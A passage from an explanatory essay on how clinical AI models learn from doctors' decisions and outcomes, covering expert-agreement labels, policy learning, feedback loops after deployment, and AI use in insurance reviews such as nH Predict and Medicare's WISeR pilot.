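De-Arteaga and colleagues select cases instead of experts. They studied a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where usually only one worker assesses each report, so nobody can check directly whether other workers would have agreed. The researchers train a model to predict the workers' decisions, then pick out the reports for which it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%.

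A confident prediction might only reflect the habits of one worker who handles most reports of a certain kind, for example on night shifts. The researchers therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more in training. They accept a case as agreed if no worker has a noticeable influence on the prediction, or if the influence is spread over many workers who mostly push it the same way. The final model then learns from a mixed label:

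label = the experts' decision, if they agree on such cases; the recorded outcome, otherwise

The researchers applied this to 46,544 reports from 2010 to 2014. The recorded outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from the home within two years. They checked the models against two facts not used to train any of them: whether the social worker who visited the family confirmed the allegation, and whether the family was offered help.

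A model trained only on removals gave too little priority to cases that were later confirmed or led to offers of help. A model trained only on the workers' decisions did better on those cases but was much worse at predicting removals. A model trained on the mixed label predicted removals about as well as the removal model and did considerably better on confirmed cases and offers of help.

This is decent evidence that agreement among experts can add something the chosen outcome misses. But professionals also decide whether to confirm an allegation or offer help, so these outcomes don't independently measure danger to the child. They are known only for the reports that hotline workers passed on for investigation, and the county has the resources to investigate only about 40% of reports.

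Agreement among experts can filter out the effect of local supply if the experts work under different conditions. If doctors in both full and half-empty hospitals admit at least 95% of patients with a certain record, bed supply is very unlikely to be driving those admissions. Doctors at hospitals A and B admit 60% and 20% of low-need patients, so the method would find no agreement there and would learn from outcomes instead.

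An influence on all the experts at once can pass through the filter. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed this by simulating the decisions of 20 experts on real emergency patients' vital signs. When the experts were mostly right and made only random errors on one group of patients, training on the mixed label gave an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.796 for outcomes alone. When every expert turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, the AUC was 0.807, no worse than with outcomes alone, because the experts' decisions about women varied too much to count as agreement. But when every expert turned away every woman, the AUC fell to 0.602.

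The medical equivalent would be a fee so generous that nearly every doctor performs the procedure, or a treatment so scarce that nobody offers it. The method would treat either pattern as expertise. The researchers suggest checking whether adding the experts' decisions sharply changes how often the model selects one group compared with another. In the failed simulation, the gap in selection rates between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 in the other simulations of bias. This check can reveal a bias against women because men provide a comparison, but a national fee affects all patients, so there may be no group to compare them with.

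### Holding supply fixed

Another approach is to record supply and then keep it constant. The developer trains the model on each patient's characteristics X together with the supply S at the time of the decision, such as the number of free beds and the fee. When the model makes recommendations, the developer sets supply to the same reference level s\* for everyone:

π_ref(T | X) = π̂(T | X, S = s\*)

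The two women with heart failure would then receive the same recommendation, whichever hospital was nearer. Recording supply can also stop the model from using hidden clues to it, such as the blood test that revealed which hospital a patient had gone to, because the test adds no information about supply once the model has it as an input.

This approach requires an accurate record of supply at each decision, and enough patients of every kind treated at the reference level of supply. It also assumes that supply is unrelated to illness missing from the records. If hospitals with more beds also had patients who were sicker in ways the records missed, the model would count part of those patients' need as an effect of the beds.

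Even if all this holds, the result is standardised practice, which may not be good practice. If supply is set to hospital A's or hospital B's level, the model reproduces that hospital's admission rates. Neither hospital's practice is best for patients, because both admit some low-need patients and send home some high-need ones. The training data didn't include patient outcomes, so the model can't be used to determine which reference level is better.

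Setting the doctor's payment to zero would, at best, make the model predict what doctors would do if they earned nothing extra. Many cardiologists would still recommend a defibrillator against the guidelines because they believe it works. If no doctor in the records worked without a fee, the model would also be extrapolating.

Holding supply fixed is less useful when doctors rank patients incorrectly. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study of heart attack tests, they did so, testing many low-risk patients and missing high-risk ones. If doctors always ranked patients correctly and supply changed only how far down the list they went, a hospital could keep the ranking and choose its own cut-off.

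### Learning a rule from estimated effects

To aim at benefit directly, a developer needs outcomes as well as decisions. Economists call the task policy learning, and its objective is:

π\* = arg max_π E[Y(π(X))]

Y(t) is the outcome a patient would have under treatment t, scored so that higher is better, and π(X) is the treatment the rule chooses for a patient with characteristics X. For a yes-or-no decision, the best rule is to treat whenever the expected benefit for that kind of patient exceeds the cost c:

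E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] > c

Suppose a hospital considers a bed worthwhile if it lowers a patient's risk of death by more than 1 percentage point. Admission lowers the risk by 4 points for high-need patients and by nothing for low-need patients, so the rule admits all the high-need patients and no one else. The estimates don't have to be exact. If the analyst put the benefit for high-need patients at 2.5 points instead of 4, the rule would still admit the same patients.

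Most policy-learning methods assume that the records contain every confounder. When some are missing, an instrumental variable, such as the rota that sends ambulances to hospital A or B, can still provide estimates of benefit for marginal patients, but the resulting rule is well founded only for them. For everyone else, a cautious developer would keep current practice unless even the least favourable bound on the benefit supported a change.

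The rule also treats patients with identical records the same way. If need is unrecorded, every marginal patient gets the same estimate of 0.57 points, which is below the 1-point limit, so none of them would get a bed.

Leaving an alternative treatment out of a model's options can also distort the rule it learns. Gottesman and colleagues trained an algorithm to decide only whether to put a patient on a breathing machine, and it recommended the machine noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but the machine was the only care it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and drugs for blood pressure to its options, the overuse disappeared. A model that can choose only between admission and discharge might likewise recommend admission for the woman whose doctor raised her dose and arranged a check two days later.

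**Hepatitis C.** In *Policy Learning With Observational Data*, Langevin (2026) worked out such a rule for Canadians infected with both HIV and hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver. Three drug treatments were in common use. At the prices Langevin quotes, a standard course costs about CAN$40,000 for Mavyret, CAN$60,000 for Epclusa and CAN$67,000 for Harvoni. Canadian guidelines give no separate advice for people with both infections, so doctors may choose a drug out of habit.

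The data came from a long-running study of patients at 19 clinics. Langevin sorted the patients into groups using 146 facts recorded before treatment, and estimated how much each drug raised each group's chance of a cure compared with no treatment. Using four groups gave the most accurate predictions for patients outside the training data. Because a doctor can't easily collect 146 facts, Langevin then built a short decision tree that predicts a patient's group from a few of them, such as scarring of the liver and certain blood results.

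In one group, about 80% of patients would clear the virus without treatment, and none of the drugs had a clear effect. In the other three, all the drugs helped, but their ranking differed slightly between groups. Langevin estimates that giving the treated patients different treatments could have saved CAN$2.5 million to CAN$4.5 million and improved their health overall.

The best rule depends on how much a health service will pay for each percentage point increase in the chance of a cure. If a CAN$40,000 course raises that chance by 50 points, each point costs CAN$800, but if it raises it by only 10, each costs CAN$4,000. Above a limit of CAN$905 per point, the drug Epclusa was never the best choice. However, choosing it risked the smallest loss if a doctor put a patient in the wrong group.

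Langevin did not rely on an instrumental variable, so the estimates assume that, within each group, the drug a patient received and how much of it they took were unrelated to how they would have responded. Langevin accepts that this is unlikely to hold perfectly. For instance, patients who respond poorly may also have more side effects and stop early, which would make completing the course look more effective than it is.

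The comparison with untreated patients may also be misleading. Doctors have no reason to prescribe these drugs to someone whose infection has already cleared, so the never-treated probably include many people who recovered on their own. Unless the recorded facts account for this, the 80% figure is too high and the estimated benefit of treatment is too low. Withholding treatment from that group would be risky without a further test, such as monitoring the patients and treating anyone whose infection persists.

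### Penalising departures from practice

When estimates of benefit are uncertain, a developer may not want a model to depart far from what doctors do. Weisenthal describes an objective that balances the two:

π̃ = arg max_π { E_π[U(T, X)] − λ · d(π, π̂) }

The first term is the patient's expected utility under the policy π. The second is a penalty for departing from π̂, the policy copied from doctors, where d measures the distance between the two policies and λ sets how much that distance matters. If λ is 0, only expected benefit counts, and as λ grows, the result approaches pure imitation.

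The pooled model of hospitals A and B gave high-need patients an 85% chance of admission and low-need patients a 40% chance. With a bed again costing the equivalent of 1 percentage point of risk, admission has a net value of +3 for a high-need patient and −1 for a low-need one. If d is the squared difference between the model's probability and the doctors', the best policies are:

| λ | High-need patients admitted | Low-need patients admitted |
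|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 35% |
| 100 | 86.5% | 39.5% |

Under the penalty, the model departs from usual practice first where the estimated gain is largest. With λ at 10, it admits every patient who needs a bed but still makes most of the useless admissions, because each does little harm. A moderate penalty can therefore correct serious undertreatment while leaving much low-value care in place.

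The main reason to accept this is safety. A penalty would have made the sepsis algorithms less likely to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, whom doctors nearly always treated intensively. But it also discourages departures from habits that should change, because d measures how far a policy departs from practice, whatever the reason for that practice.

A policy that stays close to usual practice is also easier to evaluate from old records, because more patients' histories match it. If a policy independently had a 95% chance of agreeing with doctors at each of 13 steps, about half of the sepsis patients' histories would match it throughout, compared with almost none if the chance were 50%.

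Two other common checks are weaker than they look. The first compares the estimated death rate under doctors' own policy with the actual rate. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a simulation study of drugs that remove excess fluid, both were 6.2%. This match suggests the researchers had modelled the doctors' behaviour well, but it is little evidence of how patients would fare under a different policy.

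The other check is whether patients did better when their doctors happened to follow the model. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* (2022) describes such a result for the AI Clinician. Survival was best when doctors gave doses closest to those it recommended, and fell as the difference grew. Confounders can produce the same pattern. If the sickest patients receive the largest doses and die most often, a rule that recommended no drugs for anyone would also seem to work, because the patients whose treatment differed most from the rule would have the worst survival.

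Weisenthal says it is hard to choose λ, the strength of the penalty for departing from usual practice. A developer can't choose it by testing which value best predicts doctors' decisions, because that test always favours more imitation. It would make more sense to apply a strong penalty where few patients received the alternative treatment and a weak one where trials or good natural experiments support a change. The developer could also replace π̂, the estimate of usual practice, with a better reference, such as doctors' practice with supply held fixed.

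Weisenthal points out that developers train chatbots with a similar objective. They reward answers that people rate highly and penalise the chatbot for moving away from a model that imitates human writing. However, the reward measures how much people like an answer, which may have little to do with whether following it would benefit the patient.

### What randomised trials can settle

A randomised trial accounts for unrecorded confounders as well as recorded ones. It can therefore show whether a treatment helped participants on average, and it does not need the assumptions about supply that the other methods require. Where a good trial exists, a developer should generally use it, and can also check an analysis of records against it.

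A treatment's average benefit is often not enough to decide who should receive it. Ideally, as Weisenthal explains, a trial would show the chance of every good and bad result for each kind of patient under each treatment, but trials seldom have enough participants. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 kinds of patient, so a trial with 5,800 patients, enough to detect the average benefit of admission in the earlier example, would have an average of fewer than six patients of each kind.

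Doctors and guideline writers rely on shortcuts, for example recommending statins to people whose risk of heart disease exceeds a cut-off such as 10%. A single cut-off may be wrong for some age groups if statins work better at one age than at another.

Many patients never enter trials. Most trials of the newer hepatitis C drugs excluded people who also had HIV if they were using illicit drugs, had weak immune systems or took certain HIV medicines. Outside the trials, cure rates among people with both infections were 10 to 17 percentage points lower than among those with hepatitis C alone. Langevin used records partly for this reason.

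There are also too many decisions to run a trial of each one for every kind of patient. ClinicNet alone covered 1,639 possible orders. Some trials would be unethical, because a doctor can't leave a dangerously ill patient's admission to chance. Hospitals could more easily justify randomising when two patients seem to need the last bed equally, since a lottery is a fair way to choose between them. Repeated lotteries would show how much such patients gain from a bed. That gain would still depend on supply, since admission helps less where nurses are overstretched and more where patients have no care at home.

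### Patients who want different things

Even perfect knowledge of every treatment's effects would not produce one right policy, because people weigh those effects differently. Suppose two people have identical medical records, and a statin would lower each one's risk of a heart attack by 2 percentage points but has a 5% chance of causing lasting muscle pain. If one thinks the pain is a tenth as bad as a heart attack, the harm is equivalent to 0.5 points of heart attack risk, and the drug is worth taking. If the other thinks it is half as bad, the harm is equivalent to 2.5 points, and the drug does more harm than good.

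Every method described here needs some assumption about what patients value. Choosing teachers by their death rates puts survival first, and learning from experts' agreement adopts their priorities. Langevin's rule counts only cures, so it needs no information on preferences. That is reasonable for a dangerous infection, but some patients might prefer one pill a day for 12 weeks to three a day for eight weeks. A trial has the same limitation if it counts side effects without measuring how much they matter to the patients who have them.

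Patients' preferences can also distort the estimates of benefit. People who worry about their health may be more likely both to accept a drug and to exercise, which would make the drug look more effective than it is. A developer also can't infer preferences reliably from past choices, since patients in Maine mostly followed their urologist's advice on prostate surgery.

A better approach is to have the model predict each outcome separately, such as the chances of survival, pain and further treatment, and let the patient weigh them. This takes more data, because the developer has to estimate the effect on each outcome, and the patient needs time with a doctor who can explain the figures. Without that conversation, the patient gets a recommendation based on whatever weights the developer chose.

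## What happens when such models are put to use?

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's advice influences the decisions that enter the hospital's records. If developers train the next version on those records, it learns partly from the earlier version's advice. A practice that began because of supply can then continue after the supply changes.

### Training on the model's own advice

In an invented example, doctors used to admit 50% of low-need patients, so a model that copies them recommends admission for 50%. New evidence then shows that these admissions achieve little, and doctors deciding on their own would now admit only 20%. If 60% of decisions follow the model and doctors make the rest as they would unaided, the next training set shows this admission rate:

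0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%

The retrained model recommends admission for 38% of low-need patients, and the training set after that shows 30.8% (0.6 × 38% + 0.4 × 20%). In general, if a is the share of decisions that follow the model, u is the unaided doctors' rate and r_n is the rate in the nth training set:

r_{n+1} = a · r_n + (1 − a) · u

Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the model and the unaided doctors by a. When a is 0.6, the rate falls to within one percentage point of 20% after seven rounds. When a is 0.9, this takes 33 rounds. If every decision follows the model, the rate stays at 50%, whatever doctors have learned in the meantime.

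The calculation assumes that the mix of patients stays the same, that the model reproduces the recorded rate exactly, and that the developer trains each version only on the latest records. If the developer instead added each new batch to the old ones, the rate in the third training set would be 40.8% rather than 30.8%. The calculation also assumes that doctors are equally likely to follow good and bad advice. If they mostly overrode the bad advice, the rate would fall faster. Finally, it assumes that unaided doctors would still admit 20%. Molitor's cardiologists took on local habits within a year of moving, so doctors who work alongside a model might slowly adopt its patterns too.

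Software that recommends the more likely decision can keep giving the same advice after retraining, even if many doctors ignore it. Suppose the old records show that doctors admitted 60% of low-need patients, as at hospital A. The software then recommends admitting all of them. If 60% of decisions follow this advice and doctors admit 20% of low-need patients in the remaining cases, the next records show 68% admitted (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 20%). The retrained software then gives the same advice, and the rate stays at 68%. The advice would change only if fewer than 37.5% of decisions followed it. If every decision followed it, no low-need patient would go home, and the records would contain nobody whose outcome could show that the admissions were useless.

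### How far doctors follow advice

Doctors change their decisions when they see a recommendation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor worked through 16 written cases of real patients with sepsis, the first four for practice. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the range of doses that earlier doctors had given to similar patients, the doses suggested by the AI Clinician, or those suggestions with a list of the five patient characteristics that mattered most.

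For the same patient, doctors who saw the AI's suggestion chose an average fluid dose that differed by 90 ml an hour from the average among doctors who saw only the data. When doctors also saw the explanation, the difference was 85 ml. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.002 and 0.007). When doctors saw other doctors' doses instead, the difference was 70 ml, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.872). The researchers ignored the direction of each difference, so ordinary disagreement between doctors could account for much of the 70 ml. The results for the blood pressure drug followed the same pattern.

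Doses varied more from doctor to doctor when the suggested dose was higher than what unaided doctors chose, and less when it was lower. This was true whether doctors saw the AI's suggestions or other doctors' doses. One possible reason is that only some doctors are willing to go above their usual dose, while a low suggestion mainly reduces the doses given by the highest prescribers.

The experiment can't show whether the advice improved treatment, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. The doctors were also volunteers choosing doses on a screen, with no patient to examine. But the results cast doubt on explanations as a safeguard. Adding an explanation made no clear difference, and doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the advice. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of 50 family doctors in which only 10% rejected wrong AI advice about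 a skin problem.

### Forecasts that appear to come true

A model that predicts outcomes can create a different kind of loop, called a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain illness survive with intensive care and 5% survive without it. One hospital has intensive care beds for only one in seven of these patients, so 10% survive overall. A model trained on its records correctly predicts a 10% chance of survival at that hospital. A second hospital, which has enough beds and gives all these patients intensive care, buys the model and starts withholding intensive care from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 20%. Survival there falls from 40% to 5%, but a manager who compared the new results with the 10% forecast would conclude that the model had been slightly too optimistic.

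The same danger exists in decisions about life support after a cardiac arrest. A forecast can also lead staff to prevent the outcome it predicts. If a model correctly predicts that 30% of a group will die without prompt treatment, and staff respond so well that only 10% do, the model looks wrong. A version retrained on the new records would rate such patients as low-risk, and staff might then stop giving the treatment that had kept them alive. A hospital could detect both problems by hiding the forecast from staff for a random share of patients and comparing their outcomes with those of the other patients, provided that the model's forecasts are uncertain enough for this to be ethical.

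### An insurer's forecast of nursing stays

An insurer that receives a fixed sum for each patient keeps what it doesn't spend, so it has an incentive to pay for less care. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, work this way. UnitedHealth, one of the largest providers of these plans, owns naviHealth, whose software nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital.

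In November 2023, patients and families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used the software in place of doctors to deny coverage. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes the lead case of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

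UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. The nurses and therapists who coordinate care can approve a stay but not refuse one. They use the forecast to plan for discharge, such as by arranging help at home, and to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies. Even on this account, the forecast can influence when staff review a patient's coverage.

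Little is public about how naviHealth trained the software. The company says the data came only from stays in skilled nursing facilities and the forecasts reflect past experience with similar patients. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, puts the database at about six million patients. Those stays presumably depended on what insurers would pay for and who could help at home, as well as on how fast people recovered, but neither side has published data showing how much. In March 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the software's design and purpose, but not its data, rules or source code (*Order*, 2026).

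The most serious allegation about the software's use comes from the health news outlet STAT, which, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast. For an 18-day stay, 1% is about four hours, so the goal presumably applied to averages. Such a goal would make the forecasts self-fulfilling. Suppose patients need 25 days on average and the software predicts 18. If 80% leave on day 18 and the rest stay 25 days, the average stay is 19.4 days. The forecast then appears wrong by 1.4 days instead of seven, although most patients left a week too early.

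Potter explains that the software's widely reported 90% error rate is the lawsuit's estimate of the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, or two in every 1,000 denials. Like the results of heart tests, the outcomes of these appeals are selective labels, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. We can learn almost nothing from them about the other 998 denials.

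A 2024 Senate investigation, which the court order cites, provides better evidence of a change. UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and review procedures as well as the software, so the increase can't be attributed to the forecasts alone. The increase also doesn't show how many of the denied stays would have helped patients. Medicare pays for a nursing facility only when a patient needs daily skilled care that isn't practical elsewhere, and some patients do better at home.

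The court has not decided whether the software replaced doctors. In February 2025 it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It still has to decide whether UnitedHealth broke a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, expert reports and the request to let the plaintiffs represent all affected patients were still to come.

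### Medicare's pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. Doctors can skip the request, but Medicare then reviews the claim before paying.

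The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, makes the case for the pilot in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. It chose services with published coverage rules and a history of fraud or overuse, and excluded emergencies. A needless procedure can cause pain, bleeding or infection, so refusing one can protect the patient as well as the budget. Doctors who get approval also know in advance that Medicare will pay. A clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits the companies' decisions.

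The companies earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews, so they profit from refusals. Just as a full ward raises a doctor's threshold for admission, this payment can be expected to raise a reviewer's threshold for approval, so that some useful care is refused. CMS tries to offset this by paying companies less if their quality scores are poor and by withholding payment for any refusal that a patient or doctor gets overturned on appeal.

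These penalties may be too small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the pilot's records and found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. It also says a company can earn up to 20% of the savings, according to Courthouse News. At that rate, a company would earn $2,000 for refusing a $10,000 procedure, or at least $1,800 with poor scores. Appeals could matter more, but only if people file them. Potter reports that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage's refusals in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. At the same rates, a company in the pilot would lose only about a tenth of its payments to appeals.

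The first months went badly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement allowed three days. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar complaints from doctors and patients. EFF's records include doctors' accounts of patients who waited in severe pain.

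Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them refused more than it approved. These numbers don't show how many refusals were wrong, because CMS had picked services it suspected doctors of overusing. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish whether anyone lost necessary care either. The delays are easier to judge, because a patient who qualifies for a procedure gains nothing by waiting two months.

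Almost nothing is known about how the companies trained their systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* reports EFF's complaint that even the type of training data is unclear. A system that checks requests against Medicare's published rules would not need to copy past decisions, but one trained on earlier reviewers' approvals and refusals would copy their habits. If developers retrained that second system on its own refusals, those habits could persist like the admissions in the first example.

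It is unclear how much AI the pilot has used. Ohio's contractor told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. An engineer told Think Global Health that CMS employees were making the final decisions and that the technology played little or no part, which conflicts with CMS's description. The early problems are therefore better evidence about the pilot's management and incentives than about what its models learned.

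The pilot's future is uncertain. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the notice creating the pilot to Congress. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. But the current government funding law expires on December 11, 2026, and opponents could use the next one to stop the pilot.

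Lowering the price of a treatment may save far more than reviewing requests for it. According to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, skin substitutes accounted for 83% of traditional Medicare's 2024 spending on the services covered by the pilot. The number of patients receiving them had grown since 2019, but the average price per service had risen much more, by 820%. In January 2026 Medicare set a fixed national rate for these products, which CMS expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90%. KFF still considers advance approval one of the few tools insurers have for limiting unnecessary care.

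### Will AI raise spending?

In *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, Kocher, Zhao and Duffy expect AI to improve quality and make care easier to get, but also to raise total costs in the short to medium term. They blame the higher costs on the fee that most American doctors and hospitals earn for each service, and on the small number of large companies that dominate the hospital and insurance markets.

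Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day at $100 each, and AI saves enough time on notes to see two more. Each visit now takes less work, but insurers pay $2,200 a day instead of $2,000. The extra $200 is well spent if the two added patients had been waiting for care they needed, but much of it may be wasted if the doctor fills the time by asking existing patients to return sooner. A practice with a fixed yearly budget per patient would have no reason to add these early return visits. Where few hospitals or insurers compete, they also have little reason to pass on their savings as lower prices.

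Kocher and colleagues base this prediction on a thought exercise, not on measurements. It fits the evidence that doctors provide more care when fees rise and that language models recommend more expensive care than physicians do. The evidence against it mostly concerns what AI could do. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's simulation suggests that better predictions could reduce the number of heart tests, and prompting language models to be frugal made their care plans cheaper. But a hospital that earns a fee for each test would lose income by using AI in either of these ways.

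Insurers have the opposite incentive, and their tools could hold spending down while hospitals' tools push it up. Disputes between insurers and hospitals would then use up some of the savings. Hospitals in Washington have already had to hire staff to handle the pilot's paperwork.
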